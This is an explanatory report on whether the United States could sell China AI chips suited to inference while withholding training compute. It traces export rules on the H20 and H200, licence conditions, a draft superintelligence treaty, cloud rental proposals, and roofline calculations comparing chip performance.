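# Selling China AI chips for inference while restricting its training compute

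## What would it mean to sell China inference chips but hold back training compute?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the processors companies use to build and run systems such as ChatGPT. Training a model and running it (inference) place different demands on a chip, so several proposals would let China have computing power for running AI models but not what it needs to train the largest new ones. The United States could adopt this alone, as export policy, or make it one term of a deal with China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that takes the second approach.

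### One small model, trained and then used

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, plus a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. A very simple model could have a single weight, w, and only the task of finishing the phrase "the cat sat on the" with either "mat" or "moon". It computes the probability of "mat" as 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which is 50% when w is 0.

Computing that answer is a forward pass. To train the model, its developer supplies the right word, "mat", and a formula for the error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word (here 0.69). A backward pass then calculates how the error would change if the weight changed slightly. The slope is −0.5, so raising w reduces the error. Finally, a weight update with a step size of 1 raises w from 0 to 0.5, and the probability of "mat" rises to 62%. Another round raises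 w to 0.88 and the probability to 71%.

Suppose the developer now freezes w and puts the model online. A user types the phrase, a chip runs one forward pass, and the model picks "mat" with a probability of 71%. The chip doesn't measure an error or update w. Running a model with fixed weights to produce outputs is called inference, while computing that changes the weights is called training.

Real models have billions of weights or more, and they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a new forward pass for each. They are first pretrained to predict a vast body of text, then trained further in stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training adjusts its weights to favour the ones that score well. A backward pass takes about twice the operations of a forward pass, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With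 Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, so training on a passage requires roughly three times as much arithmetic as reading it. The bigger difference is coordination, because the thousands of chips in a large training run work on the same weights and have to keep combining their updates, whereas two chips answering different users need not exchange anything.

### What the chip has to do, and what a licence does

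An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying big tables of numbers. Nvidia's GPUs are the standard example. US export rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by bit length keeps its TPP about the same. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824.

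Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its attached memory, often limits inference speed. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each and the chip reads 4 trillion bytes a second, reading all the weights once takes 17.5 milliseconds. The chip must do this for every token, so a single user can get at most about 57 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Operators serve many users at once to share each reading of the weights, but each user's conversation also takes up memory. According to Somala's *Ban the H20*, chips typically use about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens, compared with 30–50% in training.

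The remaining property is interconnect, the links that let chips exchange data and work on one job. Training depends on these links when thousands of chips combine their updates.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), it keeps a list of controlled goods and a separate list of foreign companies and people to whom sales need special permission. A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to China applies to BIS for a licence. For some goods BIS starts from a presumption of denial, and in practice it usually refuses. For others it decides case by case, and it can attach conditions. BIS has the most control before the chip leaves. Afterwards, its control depends on what the buyer promised and what anyone can find out.

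### Selling chips that are poor at training

The simplest way to draw the line is by chip specifications. The United States limits arithmetic speed, interconnect or both, but not memory bandwidth. Chipmakers then design a product within those limits.

Nvidia's H20, introduced in late 2023 for the Chinese market, came about this way. It has much less computing power than the company's full chips but good memory. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note on the controls, describes it as ill-suited to training large models and ideal for inference. Controlling chips by specification has a large practical advantage, because BIS can check the specification before the sale and nobody has to know what goes on in a Chinese data centre.

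When the Trump administration decided in July 2025 to let H20 sales resume, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack". That aim supports selling chips but gives little reason to distinguish between inference and training, since Chinese developers could become just as dependent on a chip that trains well. Rhodium Group calls the logic a "sliding scale", in which the United States permits better chips as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, improves its own. The limit therefore rises with Huawei's products, and nothing stops it from rising far enough to allow chips that are good for training.

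John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), proposed a related but stricter plan in a letter to Lutnick that August. He would let China buy only chips marginally better than the best it can make in commercial quantities, and would cap its total AI computing power at 10% of America's. The overall cap addresses a weakness of per-chip limits, which is that a buyer can make up for slow chips by buying more of them. But memory bandwidth is one of the four chip specifications he would limit, so the plan would restrict inference as well as training.

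### Selling capable chips on conditions

Alternatively, the US can allow sales of a capable chip and put the restrictions in the licence. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, a full data-centre chip, and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The ceilings are a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so these ceilings don't limit sales to inference-only chips. In the bureau's announcement, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, defended the sales as taking place "under controlled conditions".

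The exporter does most of the checking. It has to certify that the chips are not for military use, and that the computing power it ships to China in a given product is no more than 50% of what it has shipped to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips over a network. An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from each shipment. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications.

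These conditions do not forbid training, and one of them presupposes it. Unless BIS agrees, a buyer that rents out the chips may not give model weights trained on them to users the licence application did not disclose. So the rule limits who gets the chips, how many they get and where the resulting models may go. A licence for inference alone would also have to ban training above some size, and someone would have to be able to check compliance in China.

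An older rule comes closer to that. BIS bars the export of many chips to China for use in a "supercomputer", meaning a cluster above a certain performance, and large training runs need large clusters. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that opposed the H20 sales, calculated in 2025 that to comply with the rule, three Chinese companies with some 1.3 million H20s on order would have had to spread them over about 500 data centres, with fewer than about 2,700 in each. The institute thought this very unlikely and concluded that the orders probably broke the rule. It may well have been right, but no inspector had checked, so it had to infer this from the size of an order and from what one buyer had published about its own model. The H200 licences have since run into a different problem, because by November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips they cover, as Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia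 halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

### Capping training by treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every mental task) likely to kill everyone if it comes soon. Their treaty is meant to prevent that, and trade is a side matter. Even so, it contains the clearest statement yet, in legal language, of the split between training and inference.

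Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 operations. For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Existing models could stay in use even if their training exceeded the limit, but nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to train them further. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, explicitly including reinforcement learning, so prompting a finished model would not count.

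Under this arrangement, China could buy good AI chips. Sales of AI chips between members carry a presumption of approval, while sales to outsiders carry a presumption of denial. The arrangement limits how the chips are used, so who owns them matters much less.

The arrangement would require inspections. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster small enough to stay undeclared could not do much forbidden training. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve each monitored run. Elsewhere, they would check that chips were serving existing models by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning declared jobs. They could also require the operator to connect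 the chips with slow cables. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs far more bandwidth between chips than inference does, so a slowly connected cluster can serve users but is of little use for training. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

Scher and colleagues do not trust a cap on training to work alone. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. After three years, a legal training run of 10^24 operations would produce what had once taken 2.7 × 10^25. They therefore also want to ban much research on better training methods, which is much more to ask of two governments than a limit on big data centres. They concede that the political will for any of this is missing.

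Some treaty advocates would also restrict inference. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency to oversee both training and running AI systems, with limits on computation for each.

### Renting instead of selling

Chinese companies could also rent computing power remotely from American cloud providers, without any chips crossing the border. CNAS's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) made the case for this in August, just after the US government had agreed to allow H20 sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue. A seller permanently loses control of a chip, whereas a cloud provider can cut off access at any time. Renting also offers more chances to bargain, because each renewal is one and buyers of physical chips return only every three or four years.

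As stated, that case covers all kinds of rented computing. Moolenaar's letter adds a restriction on training. He would let Chinese customers use American clouds within the same technical limits as for chip sales, require the providers to log each job, and bar military users and "any Chinese users attempting frontier AI training runs". The cloud company would do the checking, since it owns the machines, can see its customers' network traffic and power draw, and can shut the machines off. Of the four arrangements, this one lets the checker see the most and requires the least from the Chinese government.

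US controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China but do not clearly cover renting the same chips to Chinese customers, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. The act itself would give BIS clear authority over remote access. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the House of Representatives had passed it for a second time by May 2026, despite resistance from industry and foreign governments. Without the act, a ban on training in rented data centres would depend largely on contracts and goodwill.

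### The assumption underneath

All four arrangements rest on the assumption that training creates the dangerous or strategically decisive capability and that inference only uses it. This was reasonable for much of the past decade, and American controls on China grew out of it. Somala describes those controls as based on the view that AI advances mainly through more pretraining.

Generating text takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. Training a model of 100 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3 × 10^24 operations, while a 500-token answer takes about 10^14. One training run took as much compute as 30 billion answers, and it had to happen in one place, or nearly so, over weeks or months. Using ten times as much compute on a single answer improved it little. The weights largely determined how capable the model was, and anyone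 without the compute for the training run could get them only if somebody gave them away.

Training was also convenient to regulate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the usual reasons: large-scale computing is detectable because it draws so much power, governments can deny people the chips, and operations are easy to count. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Neither threshold counts the operations a model performs once it is in use.

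The assumption has two parts. The first concerns where capability comes from. The second, that a rival with plenty of inference capacity but limited training capacity is tolerable, is weaker and was open to doubt from the start. Rhodium Group objects that inference chips would relieve the shortage that matters most to Beijing's plans for spreading AI through factories and logistics. Scher and colleagues also qualify their own proposal, saying that controls have to cover inference as well once a model exists that can do catastrophic harm in use or automate much of AI research.

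Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, appeared in late 2024. OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known one, and DeepSeek's R1 followed within months. These models get better results by using more computing on each question. Their developers also train them partly on text that models generate, and generating that text is inference. The Institute for Progress argues that inference played little part in building the best models when the export rules were written, and that this has since changed.

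Whether the bargain can still work depends on three things. First, selling by specification achieves little unless chips sold for inference are bad at training. Second, licence conditions, treaties and rental contracts all require someone to be able to observe what the chips are doing. Third, a limit on training must still limit what AI systems can do. Otherwise, none of the four approaches will work, even with better chips and better inspectors.

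## What has the United States allowed so far, and what came of it?

The United States has never had a rule that lets China buy chips for inference but not for training. Since 2022 it has limited particular chip properties and revised those limits several times, usually after Nvidia had designed a chip that fell just within them. Training and inference depend on different properties, so each limit may have held back one more than the other, whatever its purpose. Only the limit that led to the H20 clearly did. Under current policy, Chinese companies can apply for chips nearly seven times as fast as the H20.

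The table gives Nvidia's published specifications for the chips involved. Arithmetic performance (TPP) and the speed of the links between chips matter most for training large models, while memory bandwidth matters most for generating text.

| Chip | Sales to China | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | restricted from 2022 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | 600 |
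| A800 | allowed until late 2023 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | 400 |
| H100 | restricted from 2022 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | allowed until late 2023 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | allowed until April 2025, then by licence | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | by licence, case by case, from January 2026 | 15,824 | 4,800 | 900 |

### 2022: arithmetic and links together

The October 2022 rule required a licence for any chip with both an arithmetic score of at least 4,800, calculated the way BIS now calculates TPP, and a total rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second for moving data on and off the chip. The A100, then Nvidia's standard data-centre chip, just reached both thresholds.

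The controls covered only chips that reached both the arithmetic and link-speed thresholds, so Nvidia only had to reduce one. It slowed the links between chips and left their arithmetic speed unchanged. The A800 is an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and the H800 is an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400.

The slower links hurt training only a little, though in principle they should have hurt it more than inference. The links that Nvidia slowed mostly join the eight chips inside one server. Between servers, data travels over an ordinary data-centre network at about 50 gigabytes a second per chip, and the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the American rule, could use the same network as the H100. Developers had to plan more carefully which chips exchanged data with which, as DeepSeek did. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two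 months, arranging the work so that the chips could calculate while they exchanged data.

### 2023: arithmetic alone, and the H20

By the time DeepSeek published V3, BIS had banned further sales of the H800 under its October 2023 rule. The Congressional Research Service describes the rule as closing gaps that had allowed Nvidia to sell its China chips. BIS dropped the link-speed threshold and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more.

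BIS also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have split an H100 into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of 3,956. All four would pass the TPP test, and a buyer could recombine them in a server. But each would have a quarter of the H100's TPP on a quarter of the silicon, so its density would still be about 19, above BIS's main threshold of 5.92. Lower density thresholds covered weaker chips, with the TPP limit depending on the density.

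The H20 has a TPP of 2,368. Its die is as large as an H100's, so its performance density (TPP per square millimeter) is about 2.9. The threshold for a chip of that density was a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall less than 2% below it.

BIS had placed no limit on memory bandwidth and had just removed the limit on links between chips. So the H20 matches the H100's 900 gigabytes a second between chips and has faster memory. With the 70-billion-weight model described earlier, a single user could get at most 57 tokens a second from an H20 and 48 from an H100. Training depends on arithmetic, which the H20 does more slowly, so a job that takes a group of H100s a month would take the same number of H20s more than six months, if both chips ran at the same fraction of their top speed.

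This is as close as American policy has come to selling inference chips while withholding training chips, and it seems to have happened by accident. BIS was trying to stop Nvidia from designing around its thresholds. Its rules tightly limited a chip's arithmetic performance but nothing else, so Nvidia built the most useful chip it could within them, which was one for inference.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in late April 2025, even though a new licence requirement interrupted sales before the quarter ended. For a little over a year, Chinese companies could buy a chip of this kind in bulk without a licence or any promises about its use.

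In December 2024, BIS placed China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips rely on, according to the Congressional Research Service. The controls applied to memory sold as a separate part, but not to memory already mounted on an H20. A Chinese chip designer could no longer buy the part it most needed for a good inference chip, while a Chinese internet company could still buy an American inference chip containing it. This favours American products over Chinese ones, which is a different aim from limiting China's training compute.

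### 2025: the H20 is stopped, then released

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This was the first limit on the sale of finished AI chips based partly on memory bandwidth, the property that matters most for inference. The government's stated reason, though, was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a concern about large clusters and so largely about training. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

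The ban lasted three months. Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed itself in July and assured Nvidia that shipments could resume. In August, BIS approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308.

Officials gave several reasons besides the hope of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and he connected the decision with a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare earth magnets. President Trump called the chip obsolete. None of these reasons concerned what the H20 is good for. It was excellent at inference despite its overall rank, and officials who judge chips by overall rank have no particular reason to limit sales to chips that are poor at training.

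After BIS stopped blocking H20 sales, Chinese officials began discouraging them. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip, which Nvidia denied building. In the following weeks, officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $57 billion on its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). According to VectorShift's summary of the call, the H20 brought in only about $50 million of that, and the large orders never materialised because of geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Even at $10,000 a chip, $50 million would buy only 5,000 chips, compared with the roughly 1.3 million that the Institute for Progress had counted on order.

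The one American chip that roughly fitted the idea stopped selling almost as soon as the US government allowed it, this time deliberately. Companies in China had ordered the chip, but Chinese officials discouraged those orders, so the halt in sales doesn't mean China lacks demand for inference chips.

### January 2026: the H200

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule five weeks later, along with *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

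A comparison with Huawei appears to have prompted the change. The House Select Committee on China (2025), which Moolenaar chairs, quoted a press report on the decision in a letter to Lutnick that December. According to the report, White House officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which used Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time. Huawei needed 384 chips to match 72 of Nvidia's. If the report is accurate, officials raised the limit because Huawei's products had improved, as the "sliding scale" that Rhodium Group described would predict.

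The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule sets ceilings of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth, just above the AMD MI325X's TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. The rule names the MI325X and the H200 as its two examples, and the government had already decided to allow both. In earlier rounds, BIS set a threshold and Nvidia then built a chip to fit under it, but this time the chips existed before the threshold. BIS also limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so a new design made for China would not qualify.

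The rule caps memory bandwidth but not interconnect bandwidth, the opposite of what a rule meant to permit inference and prevent training would do. Exporters only have to report a chip's interconnect bandwidth and have a laboratory confirm the figure. The H200 is a strong training chip. It has the same computing power and interconnect bandwidth as the H100, on which American companies trained many of their leading models in 2023 and 2024, and it has more and faster memory.

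The remaining conditions limit quantity and protect American customers. The 50% ceiling on shipments to China is based on all deliveries of the same chip in the United States up to the date of the application, so if Nvidia had delivered a million H200s there, it could send half a million to China. Because the ceiling leaves out other chips, and American companies had largely moved on to newer ones by 2026, it is a poor measure of how China's total computing power compares with America's. The exporter also has to certify that the sales will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers need.

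The Chinese buyer has to describe how it screens customers and secures the building. If it rents the chips out over a network, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended users from China and seven other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The ban on military users also covers remote access to the chips and to algorithms trained on them.

The independent laboratory only confirms that the chips are no better than the exporter stated, so its tests cannot show how the chips are later used. The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The laboratory can test them there and, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains, the government can charge a 25% tariff.

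The word "inference" occurs once in the rule, in a passage requiring the Chinese data centre to limit the computing it rents out, "including AI model training and inference", so that unauthorised users cannot access the chips. BIS therefore had both activities in mind and treated them alike. Elsewhere it explains that the conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply. That aim can be defended, but it is different from allowing inference while restricting training, so the results below are evidence about selling training chips under conditions.

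### Licences, shipments and the November halt

For months, hardly anyone outside the government knew how many chips BIS had approved. In November 2026, House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Brian Mast used his powers under the export-control statute to publish the licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the statute's history.

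Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that companies sought to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868 across 21 applications, according to Associated Press reporting in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. The Pentagon has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

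If all the approved chips were H200s, together they could do about four and a half times as much arithmetic per second as the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had on order in 2025. But a licence only permits a sale, and few sales followed at first. Under Secretary Kessler told Congress on 14 July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

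By then the Chinese government was the obstacle. The first significant deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August, once it had begun to grant import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the United States was thought to have allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, and that Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. The committee's records later gave a higher figure for Tencent's approvals. In practice, staying outside the mainland meant Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run the chips, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out.

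So about 600,000 H200s piled up in Hong Kong, according to an early November Reuters report that AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each in the preceding months, and small quantities had come in through intermediaries. Buyers were evidently still short of them, since by the end of October a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier.

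On 17 November, Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its forecast. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive the week before when Jensen Huang resigned, announced the halt. AsiaOne reported that she gave no reason and didn't say whether it was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of the $108 billion in total revenue it had forecast for that quarter. The $108 billion forecast had assumed no such sales.

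The revenue and the chip count don't fit together well. If 600,000 chips brought in $2.4 billion, each sold for $4,000, but the Chinese price a year earlier worked out to nearly $40,000 a chip, including its share of the server. At $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, the quarter's revenue corresponds to between 60,000 and 96,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stockpile as sold, or the estimate of 600,000, which came from two unnamed people, may have been too high. The revenue figure is more reliable because Nvidia reported it to investors, and it fits better with several companies having received about 10,000 chips each.

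Kessler's "very small quantity" and the later 10,000 per company are small compared with the number of chips licensed, but not compared with the number needed for a training run. Ten thousand H200s working at 40% of their top speed perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second, enough to repeat DeepSeek V3's training run of 3 × 10^24 operations in about nine days. A company would not need the other hundred thousand chips to train a model of that size.

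The administration kept its sales policy after the halt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", Broadband Breakfast reported. Days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security had tightened Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists the training of advanced models as a target. As of early December there was no news of Nvidia resuming shipments. The January rule remains in force, but very few chips are going to China under it.

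### The split that Chinese officials preferred

Chinese officials seem more willing to let companies buy American chips for training than for inference, the reverse of a policy that would sell China chips for inference and restrict training. According to AsiaOne, the technology publication The Information reported in July 2026 that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. For inference, they wanted companies to use Chinese processors first.

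This is a single report that Chinese ministries have not confirmed, but it would explain what happened. Reuters notes that Chinese chips do not yet match the H200, particularly for training and when the H200 is used with Nvidia's software. Inference is easier to move to domestic hardware because each job needs fewer chips working together, and it gives Huawei and its competitors a large, steady market. A government that wants to end its dependence on American chips, but still wants good models in the meantime, would import chips for training and protect the inference market for domestic companies.

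If the report is right, this is a problem for the bargain, because the United States would be offering the chips that Chinese officials most want to buy at home and withholding the ones they are willing to import. The collapse in H20 sales in the second half of 2025 also suggests this.

Chinese companies may see it differently. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card that complies with the export rules. At a list price of roughly $12,000 a card, the order comes to more than $35 billion. Chinese officials could block it, as they did the earlier orders for 1.3 million H20s. But three of the country's largest buyers of computing power were willing to commit that much money to chips much less powerful than the H200, in a year when the US government had licensed them to buy the H200.

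## Can a chip sold for inference train a large model?

Nvidia's H20s can train a large model, but they take nearly seven times as long as the same number of H100s. How much that matters depends on the size of the training run and how many chips the buyer can get. The effect has become easier to judge since 2025, because Chinese companies have trained several large models on chips that are slower or harder to use than the best American ones.

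### Operations per byte

A chip running a language model fetches numbers from memory and does arithmetic on them. It can do both at the same time, so the slower of the two limits the chip's speed. Which one is slower depends on the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it reads.

A layer of a model is mostly a table of weights. For each token, the chip does two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition, and a 16-bit weight takes up two bytes. So a chip that reads the table and uses it for one token performs one operation per byte. If it uses the table for 32 tokens each time it reads it, it performs 32 operations per byte. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gives the general formula. With a table of N × K weights and M tokens, the chip performs 2MNK operations and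 reads 2NK bytes, so the intensity, meaning the number of operations per byte, is M.

In the roofline model, a chip's maximum speed on a job is the lower of its peak arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the job's arithmetic intensity. Plotted against intensity, this maximum rises in a straight line and then goes flat. The corner, called the ridge, is at the intensity equal to peak arithmetic speed divided by bandwidth. *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) puts the ridge at 295 operations per byte for the H800, which has the same arithmetic speed and memory as the H100, and at 31 for the H20-3e, a version of the H20 with more memory. The ordinary H20's ridge is at 37.

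Training is far to the right of the ridge, where the chip's arithmetic speed limits performance. The developer has all the text in advance, so the chip can process thousands of tokens through a layer each time it reads the weights. Reading a user's prompt works the same way, because the whole prompt is available from the start.

Generating the answer is different because each token depends on the one before it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the arithmetic intensity for a single user at one to two operations per byte. An H100's ridge point is 295 operations per byte, so it can use less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity when serving one user. A chip with far less arithmetic capacity can therefore generate the answer just as well.

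### The H20 against the H100

The H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 148 trillion for the H20. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that figure for the H100, but the higher number applies only when half the weights are zeros in a set pattern. The H20 reads from memory faster, at 4.0 trillion bytes a second compared with the H100's 3.35 trillion.

With these numbers, the roofline gives the maximum tokens per second each chip could generate at different batch sizes, where batch size is the number of users served at once. The table uses the earlier 70-billion-weight model, with one byte per weight. Halving the size of the weights doubles the operations per byte, but both chips also do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so the two effects cancel.

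| Users at once | H20, tokens a second in total | H100, tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 37 | 2,100 | 1,800 |
| 44 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| 295 | 2,100 | 14,100 |

Up to 37 users, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the H20 is 19% faster. At 37 users the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit, and adding more users slows the service for each of them. The H100 matches it at 44 users (148 divided by 3.35), and its lead grows until 295.

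The H20 is also slow to start an answer. Reading a 10,000-token prompt requires 1.4 × 10^15 operations, which takes at least 4.7 seconds on one H20 and 0.7 seconds on one H100.

The table leaves out stored context, and without it the H20 looks like a poor inference chip for any company with many customers. To write each new token, the chip must read the intermediate results it saved for every earlier token in the conversation. Users share the weights but not this context, so each extra user adds bytes to read as well as operations. Arithmetic intensity therefore approaches a ceiling as the batch grows, according to *WaveFront Decoding* (2026), and longer contexts lower the ceiling.

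Suppose an eight-chip server runs the same model for people whose conversations are 10,000 tokens long, and each token of context takes up 0.3 megabytes, which is typical for a model of this size. Each conversation then needs 3 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and 190 conversations. Eight H20s have 768 gigabytes, enough for the weights and 232 conversations. Both servers have to read almost everything in memory for each token, which takes about 24 milliseconds. The H20 server therefore generates about 9,700 tokens a second across all conversations, about 20% more than the H100 server's 8,000, even though both batches are several times larger than 44.

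How much context slows inference depends on the model, though. DeepSeek compresses its stored context heavily, but does more arithmetic on each byte as a result. Meng and Pan calculate about 242 operations per byte for this step. That suits the H800, which DeepSeek trained on and which has a ridge of 295 operations per byte. The H20-3e's ridge is 31, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again, even with long contexts.

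Meng and Pan, who work at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, modified the design so that the same model could run with only 16 operations per byte. On eight H20-3e chips, this raised the output of a converted DeepSeek model by 22–35%. Its average score on eight tests barely changed (77.79% against 77.84%), although it became noticeably worse at predicting text. So some Chinese engineers are fitting models to the chip they are allowed to buy.

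Real chips fall well short of the roofline. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), an H100 serving one user with models of seven to eight billion weights reached 19–31% of the speed that its bandwidth should allow. A much cheaper Nvidia card, the L4, reached 35–81% of its own, lower limit, because a small job doesn't give a big chip enough to do. The Institute for Progress says the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which is almost exactly the ratio of their bandwidths. That figure comes from a November 2023 article, when the H20 was new, so it was probably calculated from the specifications too.

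### A training run on H20s

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token. At six operations per weight per token, that makes 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A company running 20,000 chips at 40% of their top speed would need about 32 days to do this training with H20s and about 5 days with H100s.

DeepSeek trained V3 at about 33% of the H800's 16-bit speed, somewhat below the 40% assumed above. This estimate comes from dividing the training operations by the 2,788,000 H800-hours DeepSeek reported, a figure Gregory Allen cites in his testimony to the House science committee. At the same utilisation, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s instead of its 2,048 H800s to finish in the same two months. That is roughly 1% of the H20s that Chinese companies had on order in early 2025.

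The H20 may be a little easier to keep in use than the H100. Its links to other chips in the same server are as fast as the H100's, but it does much less arithmetic per second, so it should spend less time waiting for data from those chips. But a cluster of 13,700 chips has failures more often than one of 2,048 and is harder to coordinate. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

The extra cost in money is small. *Every FLOP Counts*, a March 2025 paper from the Chinese payments company Ant Group, lists hourly prices for five unnamed kinds of chip. One has the speed and memory of an H20 and costs 5.64 yuan an hour, and another matches an H100 or H800 and costs 27.5 yuan. The H20-like chip costs about 38% more per operation. At these prices, the 32-day run costs about 87 million yuan and the 5-day run about 63 million. The difference is a little over $3 million, too little to stop a company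 like Tencent.

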